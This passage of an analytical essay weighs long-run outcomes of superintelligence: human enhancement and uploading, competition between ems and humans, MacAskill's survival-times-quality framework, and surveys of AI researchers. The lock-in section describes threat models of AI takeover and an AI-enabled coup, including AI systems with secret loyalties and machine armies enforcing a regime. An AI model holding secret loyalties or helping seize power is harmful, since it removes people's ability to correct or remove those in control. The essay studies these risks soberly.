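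The last common objection is that only some people would benefit. Gwern expects that if today's IVF patients could choose among hundreds of embryos, their children would soon dominate elite positions. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, worries about stigma and parents treating children as products, and recommends that policymakers consider a ban, with possible exceptions for serious diseases. Supporters can answer that a small group of enhanced researchers would help everyone if they made superintelligence safe, and that prices may fall. The first answer conflicts with Musk's hope of spreading intelligence widely, because a few people would have far more of it and everyone else would have to trust them. A ban would deprive the research strategy of its most developed genetic method, but the loss would be small until selection can add much more than a few IQ points.

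## Human enhancement after superintelligence

People who survive the arrival of superintelligence could use its discoveries to enhance themselves. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers lists four possibilities for people in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means that people and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. Inferiority means that they share a world in which people are the weaker party. Integration means that people become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by uploading their minds and then enhancing the uploads.

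Chalmers prefers integration, mainly for reasons of self-interest. He compares isolation to a society that blinds itself to progress elsewhere. Inferiority may be unworkable because the machines will almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and he thinks it would also make human lives much less significant. Even if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, he would rather be their peer.

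These are reasons to want integration, but they don't make it likely. The four possibilities can occur together. For example, some people might upload while a religious community cuts itself off. An estimate of the chance of integration therefore has to specify how many people integrate.

### Four factors

The chance of a lasting future in which enhanced people keep control can be written as a product:

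P(enhanced future) = C × F × W × L

- C is the chance that people survive superintelligence and keep control.
- F is the chance that radical enhancement is then feasible.
- W is the chance that the law permits it and a substantial number of people want it.
- L is the chance that enhanced people last, or leave successors they chose.

Each factor after C is conditional on the earlier ones. "Radical" has to mean something like healthy lives of 150 years or more, or thinking far better than today's best minds, because a weaker definition would include the effects of coffee. Control includes worlds where an aligned AI makes most decisions but people can still change its course. The product excludes worlds where enhanced people live under an AI takeover.

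All the disagreement about alignment and takeover is disagreement about C, which could be anywhere from under 0.1 to over 0.97, depending on whose estimate of disaster one trusts and how they define disaster.

### Whether radical enhancement is feasible

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) gives the most detailed forecast. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

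Amodei argues that much of biology depends on a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, that give scientists new ways to measure or change living things. The same small groups of researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that far more talent could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold, but he doubts a hundredfold is possible, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

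The results he expects include a human lifespan of about 150 years, control over weight, appearance and reproduction, and some improvement in most mental abilities. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably won't happen within those 5 to 10 years.

The lifespan forecast is the weakest part. Amodei notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and that another doubling would continue the trend. But most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, and the longest human lives have barely changed. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would need different methods, but he still relies on the trend. His better evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and some turtles live for 200 years. He also notes that nobody could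 confirm a doubling within ten years, since people would first have to live to about 150.

Amodei has repeated the forecast since. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he told a panel at Davos in January 2025 that lifespans could double in as little as five to ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right". A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he was more guarded about enhancing the mind. He saw "a chance" of technology that raises human intelligence, and warned that it might also make people more unstable or more eager for power. He wrote that mind uploads carry risks he finds "disquieting".

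Ray Kurzweil still expects people to merge with machines around 2045, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Brain-computer interfaces would add layers of virtual neurons, running in the cloud, to the human cortex. The book also predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each year of research adds more than a year to people's remaining lives. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) gives his date for this as 2030 and reports his claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. In a later statement, collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, he puts escape velocity at around 2032.

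Kurzweil told Science Friday that escape velocity would not make anyone immortal; accidents would still kill people. If someone's risk of death stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly that of a young adult today, their chance of living another 900 years would be 0.999^900, or 41%. Kurzweil's claim about a person who reaches 1,000 is therefore plausible if escape velocity arrives and lasts. The date is doubtful, because medicine would have to defeat ageing within a few years, and no treatment has yet clearly slowed ageing in humans.

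*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well. It then considers life at technological maturity, when civilisation has nearly every technology that physics allows, but gives no date. At that point, Bostrom writes, human nature becomes "entirely malleable". Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, describes some of his examples, such as tiny robots that could exercise people's bodies while they sleep and AI that could edit new knowledge and skills directly into their brains. Since Bostrom assumes success, the book is evidence about what F might include, but not about how large C is.

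The three authors disagree far more about how fast enhancement will come than about whether it is possible. Speed matters little for a long-run estimate, because people who keep control will have centuries to work on it. There is also some evidence from nature that the goals are achievable. Long-lived animals show that a large body can last well beyond 122 years, and the best human minds have brains of ordinary size, so it should at least be possible to bring everyone near their level. Going far beyond it is less certain, since nobody knows how much a biological brain could change and still work. An F of 80% to 95% seems reasonable over a thousand years, but it should be much lower over ten.

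### Whether people would allow it and want it

Surveys suggest that most people currently do not want a brain implant. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad, and 78% would not want such a chip themselves. They were more open to gene editing that would greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, which 48% said they would want for their own child.

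Public support for changing human biology depends heavily on the purpose. When Pew asked in 2018 about changing a baby's genes, 72% approved of treating a serious disease the baby would be born with, but only 19% approved of making the baby more intelligent. Support for extending life falls in between. In 2013, 38% of Americans told Pew they would have treatment to live to at least 120 and 56% said they would not, although 68% thought most other people would. In 2020, 45% of academic philosophers said they would choose immortality and 41% said they would not.

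These surveys are poor guides to demand after superintelligence. Respondents are judging products that don't exist, and they imagine the risks of present-day surgery. In the 2021 survey, 59% said brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. Amodei adds that people often condemn a new technology and then use it. He says people mostly adopt medicines and phones, which they choose for themselves, while politics has held back nuclear power, which needs a collective decision.

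The low figures are also high enough for many purposes. If the law permits enhancement and only 1% of eight billion people choose it, 80 million people become enhanced. Longer life would then raise their share of the population, even if demand never grew. Suppose one in ten people chooses a treatment that lets them live 1,000 years on average, and everyone else lives to 90. With a steady number of births, the treated share of the population eventually becomes

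(0.1 × 1,000) / (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 90) = 55%

So in a free and long future, enhanced people could become the majority although nine people in ten always refuse.

A ban could stop this, but it would have to hold everywhere and for a very long time. If a worldwide ban had a 1% chance of failing in each decade, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of lasting five thousand. Past bans are a weak basis for estimating that failure rate because human governments enforced them. If people told a superintelligence to prevent enhancement, it might enforce the ban almost perfectly for as long as it existed. W therefore depends more on who gives the instructions when superintelligence arrives, and on whether later generations can change those instructions, than on average opinion.

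W should be lower if the outcome requires most people to be enhanced. Amodei worries that some people will opt out of AI's benefits, including those that would improve their decisions, and so fall further and further behind. He rejects coercion and expects the problem to fade with time.

### The competition objection to merging

Enhanced people might appear and then disappear. Kurzweil thinks merging with AI would prevent this. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports that when he was asked about AI taking people's jobs, he answered that people will become much smarter "because we're merging with AI". The objection is that the biological part of a merged mind would slow down the rest, so competitors with no biological part would win.

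A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how large the handicap could be. Suppose a biological brain performs a share b of the steps in some task, at ordinary human speed, and a machine performs the others s times faster. The merged mind then works faster than an unaided human by a factor of

1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

If the brain handles 1% of the steps and the machine does the rest at 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, the merged mind runs at about 50 times human speed. That is half as fast as the machine alone, which might be tolerable. But if the machine speeds up to a million times human speed, the merged mind still can't exceed 100 times human speed, so the machine alone is 10,000 times faster.

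People could reduce b by leaving more to the machine. If the brain handled only one step in a million, the merged mind would again run at about half the machine's speed. But the person would then be less a participant in the thinking than a shareholder who occasionally approves a plan. Kurzweil accepts this shift. In an older interview, WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he said that the non-biological portion of human intelligence "will predominate" over time. He considers the result a more capable person, but as the non-biological portion grows, a competitor loses less by leaving out the biological one.

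Chalmers concludes that people who want to match superintelligent machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Uploading would remove this biological bottleneck, but it would also put people in competition with copies of themselves.

The economist Robin Hanson analyses that competition in *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated brain. If an em earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another copy. Copying continues until wages fall to about the cost of the hardware and electricity. Biological humans can't live on such a wage, so they have to rely on investments. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few exceptionally productive people, and to spend most of their time working. He still pictures them as recognisably human, with friends, loyalties and some leisure.

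Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes possible futures in which minds might lose consciousness or the pleasures people value. In one, uploaded minds find it efficient to replace parts of themselves with standard modules that are better at arithmetic, language or planning. Eventually modules do everything, and the result is a rich and complex economy in which nobody may be conscious. In another, minds stay conscious but give up play, art, humour and love, because minds that do only useful work outcompete the rest. Bostrom points out that the pleasures people value evolved because they helped human ancestors reproduce, and that nothing guarantees they will keep doing so.

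Over a long period, a small handicap in growth would lead to a large gap in wealth. Suppose two groups begin equally rich. One group's wealth grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a little more on enjoying life and its wealth grows by 9%. After a century the faster group is 2.5 times as rich as the slower one, and after a thousand years it is more than 9,000 times as rich.

But the slower group has also become extremely rich. Falling behind leads to extinction only if the faster group takes the slower group's property, outbids it for something it needs to live, or destroys its environment. The competition objection is therefore strong evidence that merged humans would lose their share of power in an unrestrained contest, but weaker evidence that they would die out, because their survival depends on what protects people who can't compete.

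### Protecting people who cannot compete

Hanson relies on property rights to protect humans. Retired people today own a great deal although younger people could overpower them, and ems would have a reason to respect human property if the same laws protected their own. Chalmers cites Hanson's 2009 argument that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers replies that an AI with far more power than people and sufficiently different values would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

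The speed of ems makes the comparison with pensioners less reassuring. An em running a thousand times faster than a human, which Hanson considers typical, would live through 1,000 years in one calendar year. Human property would then have to survive 50,000 years of em politics during a fifty-year retirement, and no legal system has lasted a tenth as long. However, the ems would give up very little by respecting human property, for the same reason that Greenblatt thinks an AI could spare people at little sacrifice.

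Coordination would be more reliable if people could achieve it. Bostrom argued in 2004 that only a "singleton" could control this kind of evolution over the long run. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government or an AI. It could tax minds that do nothing but compete, subsidise activities that people value, and limit copying.

The limit on copying would have to be worldwide, because one group that refused it could eventually consume everyone else's share. Smith's blog review *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* reports the book's warning that freely multiplying uploads would outpace even the colonisation of space. Copying is exponential, whereas the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. If eight billion uploads doubled in number every year, after 200 years they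 would outnumber the atoms in the Milky Way, while the most distant colonists would have crossed less than 1% of it. An agency strong enough to enforce the limit on every group could also become a tyranny that nobody could remove.

An aligned superintelligence might provide the protection directly. Amodei expects that AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that comparative advantage no longer gives people work. He suggests AI systems might then run the economy and distribute resources to people by standards that ultimately come from human values. Kurzweil likewise thinks society will have to provide "some stipend to everybody". Under both proposals, people would live on what others allow them, even if enhancement made them far more capable than they are now.

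These replies shift the question from whether merging makes people useful to whether something keeps protecting them once they are no longer useful. If the protection holds, people don't need to merge to survive, and can enhance themselves because they want to. If it fails, a merger that keeps the biological brain would probably only delay their defeat.

L is conditional on people having kept control, which must include some ability to restrain competition. Someone who sets C low because they expect economic competition to gradually disempower everyone would therefore count that danger twice if they also set L low for the same reason. L should reflect only what could still go wrong afterwards, such as limits on competition that decay over thousands of years, enhanced people seizing power from one another, or people slowly changing into something that no longer counts as human.

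### When gradual change becomes replacement

Uploading raises two separate questions, which Chalmers discusses in turn: whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person.

Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness must then either vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take the person from full consciousness to none. If it faded, there would be people who had lost most of their experience but sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness would stay. Those who believe that only living tissue can be conscious can accept the fading, because the devices would make the person insist that nothing had changed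 whether or not experience had faded. The argument also assumes that a device can copy everything relevant about a neuron.

An upload might be conscious and still be a different person from the original. Suppose a scan creates a digital copy of a man called Dave and leaves his brain intact. The man with the brain still seems to be Dave, and the copy doesn't. Destroying the brain during the scan shouldn't turn the copy into Dave, so destructive uploading appears to kill him. But suppose instead that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. He seems to survive each operation, so he should survive all of them. Shortening the process to hours, then seconds, then an instant doesn't appear to change anything essential, so instant uploading appears to preserve him.

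These arguments have opposite conclusions, so at least one is unsound. Optimists can reply that the intact-brain case resembles a person dividing in two, and that Dave survives as both the original and the upload. Pessimists can reply that the intermediate stages matter, just as replacing a ship's planks one by one preserves the ship, while building a copy from scratch does not. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading but unsure about destructive uploading.

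People also disagree about whether a person would survive being uploaded. Of the roughly 1,000 academic philosophers who answered a 2020 survey question, 54% considered replacing a brain with a digital emulation to be death, and just over a quarter considered it survival. People interested in cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains for possible revival, are more hopeful. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. They chose to take part, so they don't represent the public.

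Chalmers predicts that most people will come to accept gradual uploading once they have friends and relatives who have done it and behave normally. He is probably right, but the procedure is meant to preserve behaviour exactly, so it would convince people whether or not the originals had survived. A similar dispute already exists about AI companions. Koçak and colleagues compared the views of two podcast guests, one of whom offered evidence that artificial partners reduce loneliness. The other did not contest the evidence but questioned whether that relief is the good people want from a relationship. More data would not settle that question, just as more uploads might not settle whether people survive uploading.

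The probabilities of "enhanced" and "extinct" can depend heavily on whether uploads are conscious and whether the original people survive uploading. Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to worlds where everyone has freely moved onto computers. They think there is a 70% chance that uploads are conscious and, if they are, a 60% chance that the original people survive the process.

| What must be true for humanity not to be extinct | Points for "enhanced" | Points for "extinct" |
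|---|---|---|
| People chose their successors | 20 | 0 |
| People chose them, and they are conscious | 14 | 6 |
| People chose them, they are conscious, and the original people survived | 8.4 | 11.6 |

The physical events are the same in every row. Strictly, the first row applies, because humanity is not extinct if it leaves successors it chose. But people who choose uploading presumably believe that the uploads will have experiences. If they are wrong, the second row seems closer to what most people care about. The third row is too strict for judging a civilisation, since everyone alive in 1800 has died and nobody says that humanity died out.

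The same difficulty arises without uploading. If each generation kept 99% of what the previous one valued, 37% would remain after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. One hundred generations ago was around 500 BC, and few people today regard the changes since then as a catastrophe. There is no obvious generation at which change becomes replacement. Consent at each step doesn't rule out replacement, because Bostrom's uploads might willingly accept every new module until nobody is conscious. A better sign of continuity would be that people understood where the steps were leading, could reverse them, and were not being steered by an AI with its own aims.

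### Working the product

The inputs below are illustrative, and no forecaster has endorsed either set. The pessimist's value for C is the highest that Soares's estimate allows, and the optimist's is well below the 99% that Pope and Belrose's estimate of takeover would suggest, so the real range is wider than these inputs show.

| Factor | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| C: people survive and keep control | 10% | 80% |
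| F: radical enhancement is feasible | 80% | 95% |
| W: it is permitted and wanted | 70% | 95% |
| L: enhanced people or chosen successors last | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of an enhanced future | 1.7% | 65% |

The optimist's result is almost 39 times the pessimist's. C accounts for a factor of 8, L for 3, W for about 1.4 and F for about 1.2. Adopting only the optimist's value for C would raise the pessimist's result from 1.7% to 13%. Adopting only the optimist's L would raise it to 5%, and adopting both F and W would raise it to 2.7%. Most of their disagreement about a future of enhanced humans is therefore about alignment and control, and very little is about biology or brain implants.

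The pessimist's L may be too low for the reason given above. If people have kept enough control to restrain competition, 70% might be more reasonable than 30%, but the result would still be only 3.9%. The optimist's estimate is more sensitive to the question of identity. If half of its 65 points come from worlds of uploads, and uploads turn out not to be conscious, only about 32 points remain. Replacing the optimist's F and W with the pessimist's would reduce the 65 points only to 40.

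## How good the surviving futures would be

People could survive superintelligence, keep control and enhance themselves, and still get a future far worse than the best one open to them. In the essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that this is likely. If humanity survives this century, he expects the future to have on average only 5–10% of the value it could have had. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote the two essays that support this estimate.

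### Survival times quality

The essays split the expected value of the long-run future into two factors:

expected value = S × F

MacAskill uses S for the chance of getting through this century without losing nearly all of the future's value, for example through extinction or a typical AI takeover. F is the average value of the future if people avoid that loss. It is measured on a scale from 0 for extinction to 100% for the "best feasible" future, which he places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. In his example, S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to his own views.

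| Change | S | F | Expected value | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| One more point of survival | 81% | 10% | 8.1% | 0.1 |
| One more point of quality | 80% | 11% | 8.8% | 0.8 |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 |
| Every surviving future is the best feasible | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 |

On these numbers, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain. The comparison measures the size of each problem but leaves out how hard each is to solve. MacAskill considers this omission the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that quality and survival are roughly similar priorities.

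The result also depends heavily on F being low. If surviving futures had 80% of the best feasible value on average, making survival certain and making every surviving future ideal would each add 16 points.

Saving the world may also be worth less than the table suggests, because a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly run in other ways. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world has a 95% chance of being the badly run one. Its expected F is then 1.9%, rather than the 10% average of the two cases.

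### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a rich, free and peaceful world, which most people would call a success, could lose most of its potential value through a single moral error that its inhabitants never notice. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion very happy people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on an Earth with restored nature and very little animal suffering.

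MacAskill and Moorhouse argue from history that such moral errors have been normal. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. Today people slaughter more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering this causes may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

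Future societies will face new moral questions, often with no safe answer. If people own digital minds as they own software today, most minds could live far worse than they need to. If digital minds can vote, they could soon outnumber human voters and take over most decisions, which would be a disaster if human values in particular matter. People might fill the universe with machines that experience nothing but bliss. That would be close to ideal if only pleasant experience matters, but nearly worthless if a good life also needs friendship, knowledge and achievement.

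One error can remove most of the future's value because that value may be the product of several factors instead of their sum. In an example from the essays, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02. Similarly, someone with good friends, good work and plenty of money can still have a miserable life because of severe depression.

The essays also give a toy model, in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has about 5% of the value of the best feasible one, compared with 14% for three factors and 3% for six. The five-factor result matches the low end of MacAskill's estimate, but nobody knows how many factors there are.

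Whether the factors are independent matters even more. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about wellbeing and population. The last column below repeats the five-factor calculation for the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score.

| Least value that counts as "good" (share of best feasible) | Chance given survival, independent factors | Chance given survival, identical factors |
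|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57% | 60% |
| 10% | 14% | 37% |
| 20% | 6% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 13% |
| 90% | 0.03% | 2% |

With an 80% chance of survival and independent factors, the overall chance of a good future could therefore be 45% if "good" means at least 1% of the best feasible value, or 0.5% if it means at least half. The prediction market on "okay" outcomes discussed earlier sets its threshold at 20%. The 45% and 0.5% figures come from an invented model, but they show that two people who expect the same futures could report chances of a good outcome that differ almost a hundredfold.

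### Whether a prosperous world is good enough

Many people would reject the claim that a common-sense utopia has only a small share of the possible value. In the essays, a future has half the value of the best feasible one if it is as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. Anyone who puts the common-sense utopia below 50% must therefore think the coin toss would be better. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this isn't intuitive, and add that an outcome can be better in this sense without it being right to gamble on it.

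The low value follows most directly if value keeps growing in proportion to the resources people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. On this view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

People who find that absurd can hold that value has a ceiling, which a happy solar system might already approach. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most views with a ceiling are demanding in other ways. If a view adds up good and bad things separately and caps each total, a civilisation of 10^22 stars could lose more than half its value because one star's worth of resources went to causing suffering. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this, but then a tiny shift in the balance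 between vast amounts of good and bad could move a future from worthless to nearly ideal.

These problems are serious for anyone who wants a formula that counts prosperity as enough. They are weaker evidence against the ordinary judgement, since the formulas that contradict it also have implications that few people accept. The framework also assumes that any two futures can be compared on a single scale, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that not all reasonable moral views allow this.

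Someone unsure which view is right could average them. In one of their examples, the common-sense utopia has 80% of the best feasible value under each of two views with a ceiling on value, and 0.01% under a view without one. The plain average is 53%, just above the 50% mark for what they call "mostly great". They consider this way of averaging arbitrary and prefer methods that give the view without a ceiling more influence, which would lower the result.

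A future that achieves only a small percentage of the best possible value could still be good to live in. A contributor to the *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) warns against picturing such futures as "barren, hollow", because even today's world with all its pain removed might reach only a tiny fraction of the best. Under a demanding view of value, a permanent common-sense utopia would count as an existential catastrophe, although everyone in it would be delighted to live there.

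### Moral convergence

Even if few possible futures are good, people are more likely to reach one if they aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People might likewise work out what makes a future good and then pursue it.

There are several reasons for hope. Many moral disputes depend on factual disagreements, which superintelligent advisers could help settle. Moral views have changed greatly on slavery, democracy and the rights of women. If people become millions of times richer, they may run out of selfish uses for their money, so even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their spending.

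MacAskill and Moorhouse think these reasons have some force but don't make convergence likely. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Once technology can supply them without limit, people will have to choose between ultimate goals, on which they agree much less. People whose ultimate goals differ can want similar things now, but very different things once they can pursue those goals much further.

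Wealth does not reliably make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. This comparison probably understates their generosity, because they reinvest most of their income. Giving is 20–50% of what they spend, according to a guess in the essays.

The deeper argument is that objective moral truths, if they exist, may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If they don't exist, there is no reason to expect different people to reach the same answer. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are best and what kind of mind to build to have them.

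This is a good argument against exact agreement, but exact agreement matters only if the target is as narrow as the essays claim. If a broad range of futures is nearly ideal, the partial agreement people already have could be enough.

### Dividing resources and trading

MacAskill and Moorhouse find trade more promising because it doesn't require most people to agree. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as many happy beings as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies, each group would get almost everything it wanted.

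This works because the two groups want different things. Trade helps much less when several groups each want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes. Suppose people who would be content with the Milky Way hold 90% of all power, and ten ambitious groups hold 1% each. If each group's share of the galaxies matched its share of power, each ambitious group would get 1%. If the contented majority sold its claims to distant galaxies, each ambitious group would get almost 10%. Every ambitious group would be about ten times better off, but whichever of them is right about morality, the future would still have only about a tenth of its possible value.

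Bargaining also allows extortion. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless a group that does care hands over resources. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats, the future would lose about 2 points of value if good and bad things count equally. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the future as a whole would be worse than extinction. Better institutions might prevent this, though MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that a legal system could reliably prevent it.

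Trade also needs many parties with something to offer. If one ruler or a few people control everything when the distant resources are divided up, there may be nobody to bargain for the correct moral view.

### Lock-in

A small group could also make its control permanent through lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of values and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

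In the mechanism MacAskill summarises, a dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AI whose goal is to enforce it. The government gives that AI authority over the police and the army, which by then consist of machines, and stores copies of it in many places. As later versions learn and change, the original can be reloaded to check that they still follow the same constitution, as if American judges could ask James Madison what a clause meant.

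Past regimes ended because rulers died, successors had different goals, subjects rebelled, rivals invaded, or new technology upset the balance of power. Advanced AI could weaken each of these causes. Rulers might live indefinitely as uploads, and could design new citizens who sincerely approve of them. Invasion would stop being a danger if one power ruled the world, or if star systems proved much easier to defend than to attack. New inventions would become rarer as people discovered most of what there is to discover.

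A regime does not need all these tools at the start. It might hold power for 10 years, use them to secure another 20, use those to secure another 40, and so on. Suppose it has a 10% chance of falling in the first period. If that chance halves in each later period, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10% per period, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, about 10,000 years, and will eventually fall.

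*Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of such risks, lists several ways an AI-enabled coup could begin, including AI systems with secret loyalties and "successful alignment to bad values". Progress on alignment raises S by making an AI takeover less likely, but the second pathway means it may also lower F by giving a would-be dictator perfectly obedient soldiers.

Lock-in can also protect good arrangements. Two countries could use jointly trusted AI to enforce a peace treaty, and a democracy could make its constitution permanent. But even a well-meant lock-in would preserve any moral errors its founders had not noticed.

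*AGI and Lock-in* is about whether lock-in would be possible, not how likely it is. MacAskill thinks it "reasonably likely" that a single dominant power will arise in the decades after AGI. He also expects the variance in the future's possible value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Neither claim gives a probability of permanent tyranny. The technical case for lock-in is fairly strong if people solve alignment, but whether one group could get far enough ahead to achieve it depends heavily on how suddenly AI advances.

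### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect no such sudden change. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to remain a tool under human control and its largest effects to take decades. A normal technology can still be important, since they also put electricity and the internet in this category.

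In slides based on *AI as Normal Technology*, his essay with Kapoor, Narayanan describes delays between the invention of new methods, their development into products, and their spread through society. A new language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. The last stage is the slowest because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to reorganise their buildings around them. Safety rules slow the process further in fields such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor also call the idea of superintelligence, as usually described, "incoherent", and recommend making society resilient instead of preparing for a single decisive moment.

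Growiec and Prettner put no probability on this future. In their decision tree, it covers the worlds where transformative AI does not arrive in the chosen period, and some of those where it arrives but people keep making the decisions.

Progress in 2026 makes one part of this view hard to maintain, that AI will stay close to human ability in demanding intellectual work. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's newsletter on mathematics and AI, that 10,000 autonomous AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians resolved a Millennium Prize problem in September by finding a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The same newsletter reports that a language model found a long-sought structure on the six-dimensional sphere.

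These results are much weaker evidence about how quickly AI will spread. Mathematics has almost none of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because a proof doesn't require customers, safety approval or a new factory. Products can still fall well short of announcements. In 2026 Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor and Narayanan investigated and found that the claim was mostly publicity with some truth behind it, according to *AI 170 Lack of Executive Order*, an AI news round-up.

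The two authors also warn against judging their view by single releases. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls it "strange" that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them supporters. This position is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test, since an impressive model would not refute it either. Adoption across the economy is a better test of their prediction that AI will spread slowly, but a clear result will take years.

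A bigger weakness is that slow adoption elsewhere may not slow the companies that build AI. They can use a new model in their own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, a few companies could have extremely capable systems while most of the economy still works much as it does now. An AI takeover or a coup would not require every business to have adopted AI first.

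A future in which AI remains an ordinary technology is also more likely to be temporary than permanent. If it had a 2% chance of ending each year, it would have a 13% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. Its main value would be giving more people time to influence when more powerful systems are built and who controls them. That would probably improve both the chance of survival and the quality of the surviving futures, but people would still have to notice and correct their own moral errors, which has often taken centuries.

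## What surveys, forecasting panels and markets report

Most of the probabilities discussed so far come from people defending an argument. Researchers have also asked thousands of AI scientists, panels of forecasters and traders on a prediction market similar questions. These questions cover several non-catastrophic outcomes as well as the worst ones, but hardly any mention human enhancement.

### Five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad

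Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, have surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research. They offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 18,500 people had working addresses, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied.

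The 2,704 people who answered this question had to assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median, 2019 | Median, 2023 | Average, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 23% |
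| On balance good | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The 2019 medians come from a separate survey of 524 researchers, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares with its own. The 2023 averages add up to 100%, with 52% for good outcomes, 21% for a neutral one and 27% for bad ones. The medians add up to only 75%, because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person. The average for "extremely good" is more than twice the median, so a minority of researchers must have given it very high probabilities.

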